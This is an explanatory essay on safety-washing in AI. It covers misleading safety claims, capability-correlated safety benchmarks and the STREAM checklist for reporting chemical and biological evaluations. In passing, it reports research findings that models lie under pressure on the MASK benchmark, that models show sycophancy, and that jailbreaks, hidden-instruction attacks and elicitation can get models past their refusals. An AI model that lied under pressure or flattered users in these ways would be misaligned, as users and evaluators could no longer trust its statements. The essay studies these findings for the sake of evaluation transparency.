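# Safety-washing in AI and minimum transparency norms for safety evaluations

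## What safety-washing is and what a safety evaluation report contains

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting an AI system, or the company behind it, as safer or more committed to safety than the evidence supports. The term is modeled on greenwashing, which is advertising that makes a company look less harmful to the environment than it is. Safety-washing matters because outsiders get most of what they know about a model's dangers from the company that sells it. Safety evaluations test whether an AI system can do or tends to do something harmful, or whether its safeguards hold. The company usually chooses these evaluations, runs many of them itself, and writes the report on the results. Governments and customers then act on that report.

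### Origins of the term

The standard example of greenwashing is the hotel bathroom card that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment, which also reduces the hotel's laundry costs. Jay Westerveld, who coined the term according to Wikipedia, concluded that the real aim was often profit. Humanewashing is the equivalent for meat and eggs, such as a drawing of a rustic farm on a carton from an industrial barn. It seems to work: *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) quotes a report of a survey in which welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy.

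*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Scholl's analogy was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected more people to pass their projects off as alignment work as the field attracted more money and attention. The post's one AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl admitted to knowing the company only from its website. A commenter on the post recalled hearing the word often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl probably spread the term but didn't coin it.

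Vaintrob's post followed six months later and extended the criticism from projects to companies. A company might choose whichever idea of safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team and show it to journalists but give it little power. The most serious harm Vaintrob lists is probably that companies have less reason to pay for safety work if they can get credit for safety from a label.

### Four forms

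Some claims are too vague to test. An invented but typical example is "Safety is at the heart of everything we build." No incident or test score could show this to be false, because it doesn't commit the company to anything observable.

A true number reported without its test conditions is more troublesome. Suppose a company announces that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but omits that testers made each request only once, in plain English, with no disguise. When they rephrased each request ten times, the model complied with a third of them. The 99% is accurate, but it leaves readers with a false belief about how well the model resists someone who is trying to get around its refusals. In consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recognises that omitting material information can make a claim misleading.

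A company can also relabel a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Imagine a developer that trains a larger model, which knows more pharmacology and so makes fewer mistakes about drug interactions. The launch post files this under safety: "30% fewer harmful answers". Patients may well benefit. But the score would have risen if nobody at the company had worked on safety at all, and the same knowledge could make the model more useful to a poisoner. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks that shares its title with Scholl's post, uses the word for this form alone. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models.)

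Safety-washing can also involve promises. Suppose a company publicly commits to giving outside testers four weeks with every new model before launch. It gives them six days with the next model, launches it, and rewords the commitment a month later. Every statement about the model itself may be true, but customers and legislators have taken the promise as a description of what the company does.

### Whether the word implies intent

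Some researchers hear "safety-washing" as an attack on the motives of colleagues who sincerely worry about AI, and would rather call weak safety research weak. The early texts allow that people involved in it can be sincere. Scholl thought that the central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but that people who earnestly care put up some of the hotel cards. Vaintrob's footnotes mention a Forbes article that sorts "ethics washers" into four groups, from the ignorant to brazen liars. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents the term as new and defines it without reference to intent, as the systematic overestimation of model safety by current evaluations.

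Legal claims can likewise rest on a statement's effect on its audience or on what the speaker knew. The FTC looks at the effect, calling an advertisement deceptive if it contains a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. At least eight US states have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, and according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege among other things that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) goes further and alleges that the company knowingly concealed serious risks and suppressed internal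 warnings, which can only be proved with evidence of what people inside the company knew.

A practical reason to leave intent out of the definition is that an outsider can often compare a claim with the evidence for it but can almost never establish what its author believed. However, "safety-washing" still sounds like an accusation even when nobody has lied, so anyone who uses the term should identify the specific gap between the claim and the evidence.

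### The objection that safety has no agreed measure

A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but it is very hard to say objectively that an AI company is doing safety wrong. The commenter feared that people would use the word "safety-washing" to attack those with a different view of what safety requires. Vaintrob largely agreed, but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane food is as settled as the commenter suggested.

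People disagree about what safety means in AI. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the techniques AI companies develop in-house under the name of safety have little to do with safety engineering, and that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from documented harms. A researcher who works on bias and one who works on loss of control could each accuse the other of safety-washing, and no measurement would settle the dispute.

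So the objection works against the accusation that a company is working on the wrong risks, but it does much less to protect a company that has made a specific claim and offered evidence for it. People can check whether a vitamin seller ran tests without agreeing on what good health is. Advertising law has dealt with such claims for decades. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) summarises the FTC's 1983 policy, an advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of support claimed.

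Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, apply much the same idea to AI research papers. They separate descriptive claims (the model scored 94% on this refusal test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). If the evidence that others can inspect doesn't support the normative claim, they want authors to narrow the claim to what that evidence does support. This approach still doesn't catch vague slogans, because they offer no evidence to check.

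### How a test becomes a public claim

Most of these claims appear in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve leading companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite. A *model report* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Companies also call it a model card or system card, and they use these names loosely. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) reserves "model card" for the model alone and "system card" for the whole product, including its filters, tools and instructions. It warns that evidence about one is often used to support claims about the other.

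Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a malicious person with a biology degree produce a dangerous virus. The developer must first define the threat by specifying who the attacker is, what they already know, and which part of the work the model might make easier. If the report omits this, readers cannot tell whether the test is relevant to the danger. For example, if the attacker would struggle mainly with laboratory work, testing the model on textbook questions reveals little about how much it would help them.

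The developer then needs test items, say 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed. Without sample questions and an account of who wrote them and checked the answers, a reader cannot judge whether the questions are hard or even whether the answers are correct. The reader also needs to know whether test items or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, because a model that has seen the answers will score higher than its ability warrants.

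The next component is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. Testers can easily get a reassuring result by accident. A model that has learned to decline questions about viruses will do badly on a virology test, but an attacker who gets around the refusals can still access its knowledge. Unless the report describes the elicitation, a reader cannot tell whether the model was unable to help or the testers did not try hard enough to get it to.

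Seemingly minor choices in how a safety evaluation is run can change its result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that companies wrap around a model to make it work as an agent. In a side experiment, turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Scores for resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose by 19.6 points. Because the two formats also used different scoring methods, the difference can't be attributed to question format alone, and it does not show that the models became safer. One scaffold, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered pooled safety scores by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions in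 that scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

The answers must then be scored, perhaps by an expert with a marking guide, a second AI model acting as judge, or a script that looks for phrases such as "I can't help". Gringras calculated that using a keyword script instead of the AI judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some of them. Without the scoring rule, a reader can't tell whether another equally reasonable rule would have produced a very different headline number.

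Suppose the virus model gets 61% of its questions right. That figure is hard to interpret until the developer compares it with something, usually an earlier model's score or a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. The model outperforms practising virologists if they average 40%, but it may be a mediocre assistant if they average 85%. The description of the group matters as much as its score, because first-year students under time pressure are a poor substitute for virologists.

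In the interpretation, the company states what the score means, for example that "the model gives no meaningful help to would-be bioweapon makers". A reader needs to know what score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, and whether it set that threshold before running the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that companies almost never publish the threshold, or the reasoning behind it, when they summarise outside attempts to draw dangerous help from a model. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that the company would have found any score reassuring.

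Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back. If the report does not connect the result to the decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the test influenced it, or whether the released version is the one that was tested. Gringras also cautions against basing the decision on a single blended safety score. In the study, such a score had an estimated reliability of 0.251, where 1 would be perfect, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which ranges from useless to very good.

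### Three audiences

A company may have privately shared information that it leaves out of its public report. The public can't compel the company to do anything, but anyone with the expertise can examine what it publishes and object openly.

A regulator can demand documents that a company has not published. Axios reported that in October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as their marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Investigators can then compare a company's advertising with its internal records, but the public may never see that comparison unless the agency sues or publishes its findings.

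An evaluator chosen by the company falls somewhere in between. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement that gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to Anthropic's internal tools. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions (the removal of information for security or commercial reasons) only in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into them. Such an evaluator sees far more than the public does, but it has this access because the company invited it.

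Vishwarupe and colleagues propose weighting a safety claim by who can examine the evidence for it. The claim gets full weight if the evidence is public, and strong but not full weight if qualified outsiders review it confidentially. If no outsider can examine the evidence, the claim may appear in a paper as context but cannot justify a release. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* recommends that the company also distinguish tests it ran but did not report from tests it never ran, because readers cannot otherwise tell them apart.

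### Good reporting and good tests

The quality of a report is separate from the quality of the test it describes. If a company runs a demanding test but gives it only one line in the report, readers cannot tell it from a poor one. Reporting standards such as STREAM, a checklist for dangerous capability tests, address that problem, but they cannot ensure that a test measures the right thing.

Gringras's original study plan, registered before any data came in, included items meant to measure sycophancy. Gringras later realised that they measured factual recall and had no safety content. Even a flawless report on those items would have given readers a precise, repeatable measurement of the wrong thing. Gringras added a real sycophancy benchmark, kept the old items as a control and described the mistake in the paper.

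## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

Outsiders can often use fairly simple statistics to detect when a company has relabelled a capability gain as a safety gain. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* introduced the method, which tests whether models that do better at mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning also score better on safety benchmarks. The study found that they did on around half of the benchmarks it examined.

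### The method

The researchers tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training in answering users. Anyone can download these models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. They ran each model on twelve capability tests, including MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

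The researchers then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's twelve scores to one capability score. This method puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out as much as possible. The more closely a test's ranking of the models matches the other tests' rankings, the larger its weight. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on LessWrong, and adamk suspected in the comments that a plain average would have given very similar results. The capability score correlates closely with the computing power used in training (96.5% for base models).

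Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100% if the orders match exactly, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. A positive correlation means that more capable models look safer.

An invented example with five models and only two capability tests shows the arithmetic.

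| Model | Maths | Science | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −2.1 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 35 | 45 | −0.8 | 52 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 | 62 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 0.8 | 63 | 71 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.1 | 71 | 48 |

Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in maths and 1.53 above in science. With only two tests whose scores rise together, principal component analysis always gives each test a weight of 0.71. So E's capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.53), or about 2.1.

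With *n* models and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. On resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), A's ranks differ by one place, B's by three and E's by four, so Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −30%.

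If the developer of model E advertises an eight-point gain in truthfulness over model D, readers should suspect that E simply knows more. A high jailbreak score would not raise the same suspicion, but E does not have one.

### Results by type of benchmark

These are some of the study's figures for chat models. The researchers reversed scores where necessary, so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
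|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from deliberately tricky text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, used as a measure of alignment | 78.7% |
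| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| TAP | Refusing when another AI model writes the jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
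| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

These results are hard to predict from a benchmark's description. ANLI and jailbreak tests both come from research on adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model copes with inputs designed to trip it up, and people have made similar arguments for both. But as capability rises, ANLI scores rise while resistance to jailbreaks falls slightly. The same split appears in image models, where the correlation with capability is 97.9% for difficult but unaltered photographs and −41.8% for images that an attacker has altered computationally.

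The ethics results suggest a distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. The researchers find this distinction useful for discussion but warn against relying on it without measuring how each benchmark correlates with general capability.

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect its correlation with general capability as much as its questions do. On TruthfulQA, the correlation drops from 81.2% to 32.8% if models write their own answers and a judge checks only that they are true. A model can do well on that version by replying "I have no comment." If answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%.

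Calibration results also depend on the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that gets 90% right and assigns 100% confidence to every answer is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score of 0.10.

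The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated. Across chat models, *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier performance and accuracy on MMLU, but only 20.1% when it used the calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but a company that used it to compare its new model with the old one would mostly be reporting higher accuracy.

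The study also gives an example of relabelling by a company. BBQ, a test for social bias, has two parts. In the ambiguous part, the text doesn't say who did what, so a fair model should answer that it can't tell. In the other part, the text contains the answer. BBQ's creators clearly present this second part as a contrast to the first, but according to the study, Google DeepMind reported higher performance on it as a safety result. Scores on the second part have a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous part.

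### What a high correlation shows

A property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability, since users benefit from fewer mistakes whatever the reason. The study argues that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist as models get more capable, and can leave the problems that shrink to the people already making models more capable.

It also does not show that a developer misled anyone. The study describes three ways capability work gets labeled as safety research: companies label it that way for public relations, researchers frame their work to appeal to grant-makers, and readers assume that anything from a well-known safety team must be safety research. The last two can happen in good faith.

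A correlation across 26 models also doesn't show why any one model improved. A developer may have raised its model's score by working on truthfulness, but the score would probably have risen anyway as the model became more capable. A higher score alone is therefore weak evidence of separate safety work.

A low correlation with general capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero, and the researchers say the low correlations they found for bias tests don't validate those tests.

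Safety benchmarks with a strong negative correlation to general capability allow a different kind of safety-washing. According to the study, tests of weapons knowledge are generally safe from safety-washing, because making a model more capable worsens its score. But a company with a weak model could still advertise an excellent score on WMDP, one such test, when the score reflects only how little the model knows.

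### Recommendations and objections

*Safetywashing* makes three recommendations. New safety benchmarks should be published with a measure of their correlation with capability. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that don't rise with capability. Developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made "differential progress", meaning an improvement in safety relative to capability.

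A commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have used more safety research. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing to improve safety. The commenter added that including more models with special safety training could lower a benchmark's correlation. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability tests and do not show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point. I see no way to answer this objection with the study's own data.

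The results for base models are a partial answer, however. These models haven't had the further training that chat models get, and their correlation on TruthfulQA is still 69.7%.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. If the truthfulness scores in the invented example ran from 70.1 to 70.5 in the same order, the correlation would still be 90%, but no company would advertise a gain of 0.4 points. A benchmark is useful for safety-washing only if its score rises a lot when capability does. adamk largely accepted this and said the paper could have been more explicit.

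The study is also limited mostly to models that outsiders can download. The researchers left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, including the difficulty of calculating the probabilities some tests need. In an appendix, they reported a capability score for OpenAI's GPT-4o that was well above the open models' scores. Readers therefore learn least about the commercial models whose safety claims reach the most people.

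### Later work

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) followed the recommendation to separate safety from capability by trying to measure honesty without measuring knowledge. Its team overlaps with that of the 2024 study. Each of the 1,500 items includes a neutral question, which elicits what the model treats as true, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The benchmark counts the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and it scores the accuracy of the neutral answer separately.

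Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation 87.3%), but honesty fell (correlation −59.9%). GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Part of the fall may come from how honesty is defined, because a model with no consistent belief can't lie, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a high truthfulness score as evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues criticise Anthropic for doing something similar in 2023, when it defined its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models give accurate and factual information.

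*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

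The same audit supports the objection about the choice of models. With seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing or failing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore very weak evidence. The 2024 study used enough models to reduce this problem, but its figures may not hold for today's models.

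AgentHarm can also make incapable models look safe, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

Some evidence suggests that separate safety work is effective. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than expected from scaling alone.

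A benchmark can be independent of general capability and still measure harm poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count a rude reply and a dangerous one equally if both fail. Yu and colleagues also note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks state the risks they leave out.

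The 2026 ICML paper *Safety Washing* proposes a broader audit tool, the Safety Washing Index. It groups the ways evaluations overestimate safety into five mechanisms and turns them into a rubric with several criteria and four formal design requirements. The paper supports each mechanism with other researchers' published results. These results are reasonable evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they don't validate the index. That would require showing, for example, that independent auditors give the same model similar grades, or that the grades predict how models behave in use.

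### Reporting safety and capability together

A developer that claims a safety improvement should report a capability score beside the safety score, and give both for a comparison model. In the invented example, E's maker would report the truthfulness score of 71, its method for grading the answers, and E's results in maths and science. The best comparison is E before its safety training. If that version scored 70, the training added one point, and greater capability probably explains most of the eight-point gain over D. If it scored 60, the training made a substantial difference of 11 points.

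Outsiders usually can't run that comparison, because companies rarely release the earlier version. They can instead compare the model with one of similar capability from another developer. Wang and colleagues found that such models can differ greatly in safety. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same score on GPQA (50.3% and 50.0%). Counting only valid responses, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, while Llama resisted 31%. Capability, at least as GPQA measures it, can't explain that gap. The 2024 study found that GPQA is also used as a safety benchmark, so developers need to say whether they are using a test to measure capability or safety.

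"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) argues that norms of this kind are unlikely to last. It reports that researchers working on image models once used robustness metrics that controlled for capability, but later papers drifted back to metrics that didn't. It favors building the control into the benchmark, as calibration error does. Where no such benchmark exists, readers still need the safety and capability scores side by side, and can at least see when a company has left one out.

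## STREAM: a checklist for reporting dangerous capability tests

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist of what companies should report about benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. The three lead authors each drafted a version from an earlier checklist. They then merged the drafts and revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Companies can use STREAM as a template for model reports, and outsiders can use it to grade those reports and more easily notice what a company has left out.

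### How the grading works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it includes all the minimum details, and a full point if it also includes all or most of a longer list. Extra detail can't make up for a gap in the minimum, so a company that describes at length how it recruited its human experts but doesn't say how many there were earns no points for that criterion.

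No test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests graded by humans, some only to tests graded by AI, and some only to tests without a human baseline. Twenty criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 23 apply to an open-ended test with expert graders and a human baseline.

The information has to be in the model report itself. Otherwise, readers would have to assemble the evidence from several documents. If a benchmark's creators published expert scores in their own paper and the company doesn't repeat them, the company gets no credit. STREAM also considers a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

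To help different graders reach similar results, five people tried a near-final version of STREAM on two model reports before its wording was settled. Grading still requires some judgement. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also helped write STREAM, applied it to company reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, two of them graded most tests separately, then all three discussed the differences and settled a few by majority vote.

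### Threat relevance

A company must explain which danger each test is about. At minimum, it must name the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI capability of concern. For full credit, it must link the test to that danger, justify the choice, and admit any major differences between the test and the real task. Otherwise readers may take a result on textbook questions as evidence about laboratory work.

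The next criterion requires the company, at minimum, to state whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or to say that the test played no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, the company must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, explain why it chose them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test.

In STREAM's invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test. The company treats a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because answering these questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. For the same reason, it treats a score above 60% as only weak evidence that the model can, and runs further tests. A low score can rule out a capability if the test is easy, but ruling one in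 takes a high score on a hard test. This criterion should keep readers from being reassured by every low score, since a model could fail a very hard test and still greatly help a novice.

The company must also publish at least one question with a sample answer, and may redact the dangerous parts. For full credit, it must say whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. Readers can then see roughly how hard the test is, and a company can't impress them with its hardest question without saying that it is harder than most.

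### Test construction and scoring

The nine criteria in this group are mostly routine. The table combines those for human graders and those for AI graders.

| What to report | Minimum | Added for full credit | Misreading prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | How many the model faced | If only part of a longer test, its full length and how the company chose the part | Taking a hand-picked selection for the whole test |
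| Answer format | Multiple choice, short answer and so on | Unusual scoring, and changes to the designers' method | Comparing scores from an easier version with scores from a harder one |
| Answer key | Who designed the test, and the key writers' qualifications if the company wrote or changed it | Quality checks, and how the company handled ambiguous questions | Assuming that the official answers are correct |
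| Human graders | Their expertise, employer and instructions, whether grading was blind, and whether they largely agreed | Their number and recruitment, how they settled differences, and an agreement statistic | Taking one person's opinion for a measurement |
| AI grader | The model, its instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades | Modifications, an example prompt, and an agreement statistic or a reason for not checking | Trusting a grader that is biased or unreliable |

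AI graders can be biased. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably.

STREAM rewards a company for disclosing what it did, even if it did very little. For example, a company can get full credit on the criterion about checking its AI grader without having checked it, as long as it admits this and explains why. The same is true of several other criteria.

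### Elicitation

The three criteria on elicitation are among the most demanding. A report must identify which versions of the model the company tested. At minimum, it must state whether any of them was identical to the released model and which had the full set of safeguards. If the company didn't test the released version, full credit requires an estimate of how the tested versions' capabilities differ from it. Early versions are often less capable, so without this estimate readers might underestimate the released model.

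The company must then list the safeguards active during testing, such as refusal training, content filters, or "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It must also state whether testers tried to get around these safeguards or used a version of the model without them. For full credit, it must describe how hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or explain why they didn't try. Full credit also requires disclosing how much refusals affected the result. Like refusals, unlearning can hide knowledge that an attacker may be able to recover.

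A model can score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did so on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. They therefore recommend testing both versions.

The last of the three criteria covers how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. At a minimum, a report must describe the prompts, say whether the model had tools or a scaffold, mention any fine-tuning, and explain how the company sampled answers (for example, whether it took the best of five). Full credit requires much more detail, including how the testers designed the prompts, limits on time or text length, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), and the data or methods used for fine-tuning, which a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" does not describe.

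These details can greatly affect a model's scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study in which individual techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

### Performance and baselines

To meet STREAM's minimum standard for reporting scores, a company must give a suitable summary number, usually the average. STREAM also recommends reporting the highest score, because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. For full credit, the company must print the number in text, a table or a labelled graph, so that readers don't have to estimate it from the height of a bar.

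The report must also give a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and to earn full credit it must state the number of runs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87% may be no better.

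However, STREAM lets the company choose the measure of uncertainty, and some measures make a result look much more precise than others. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reports that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on its 322 questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of about 2.8 points (the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 322). The ±0.3 is therefore presumably the variation when SecureBio repeated the same questions. Both figures are legitimate, but the smaller one doesn't reflect how much the score might change with a different set of virology questions.

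The company must also say whether it tried major variations, such as other safeguards or tools, and what happened. For full credit under the expanded rubric, the company must confirm whether the report includes the most worrying score from any variation, which makes it harder to run several versions of a test and publish the mildest result. This is the only place where the rubric mentions contamination.

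Readers also need something to compare the model's score with. If the company compares the model with people, it must at least report how many people took the test, their qualifications and average score, how much time they had, and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also report how they were recruited, what incentives they had, the uncertainty in their score, and any differences between their test and the model's. If experts do badly because they are tired or unpaid, the model will look more dangerous than it is, so these criteria also protect companies from overstated risk.

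A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as an earlier model's score. For full credit, it must support its explanation and justify the alternative. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect when a company compares each model only with the previous one, because every step may look small while the absolute level becomes alarming.

### Interpretation

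The five criteria in this group apply once to the whole set of chemical and biological tests. The company must state its conclusion about the model's capability or risk and how that conclusion affected its decisions. For full credit, it must also explain how much each test contributed to the conclusion and mention any other important evidence. Otherwise, readers might assume that a prominently reported test determined the conclusion when the company gave it little weight.

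It must then describe what results would have changed its conclusion, including at minimum the combination that would have led to a *higher* risk rating. In STREAM's example, the fictional company would have raised its rating if at least three of five conditions held. One was that the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another was that novices who used the model gained at least 30 percentage points. Readers can see from these falsification conditions that some results would have worried the company.

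For full credit, the company must also state whether it pre-registered these conditions, either publicly or with a credible third party. Pre-registration means recording the test, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before running the test, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. It prevents a company from quietly raising the threshold after seeing the score. But the criterion only requires disclosure, so a company that says it did not pre-register earns the same credit as one that did.

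Companies may object that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this. They suggest that companies publish an "indicative" set of results that would signal much higher risk than expected, which they could still reinterpret given new information. They note that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks but could explain better how the results combine. I think this is a reasonable compromise, because a company that departs from its indicative thresholds at least has to explain why.

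The report must also include a forecast of how better elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. If anyone can download the model, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. For full credit, the company must explain the forecast and estimate when its models might reach an important risk threshold. This should stop readers from treating a test result as permanent.

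The company must also disclose how long its safety team, or whoever else was responsible, had to consider the results before release. A general statement meets the minimum, and a rough number of days earns full credit. McCaslin and colleagues point to past releases where people had only hours or days. STREAM doesn't set a minimum period, so a company that gave its team one afternoon could still earn full credit by reporting it, though few companies would want to disclose so short a review.

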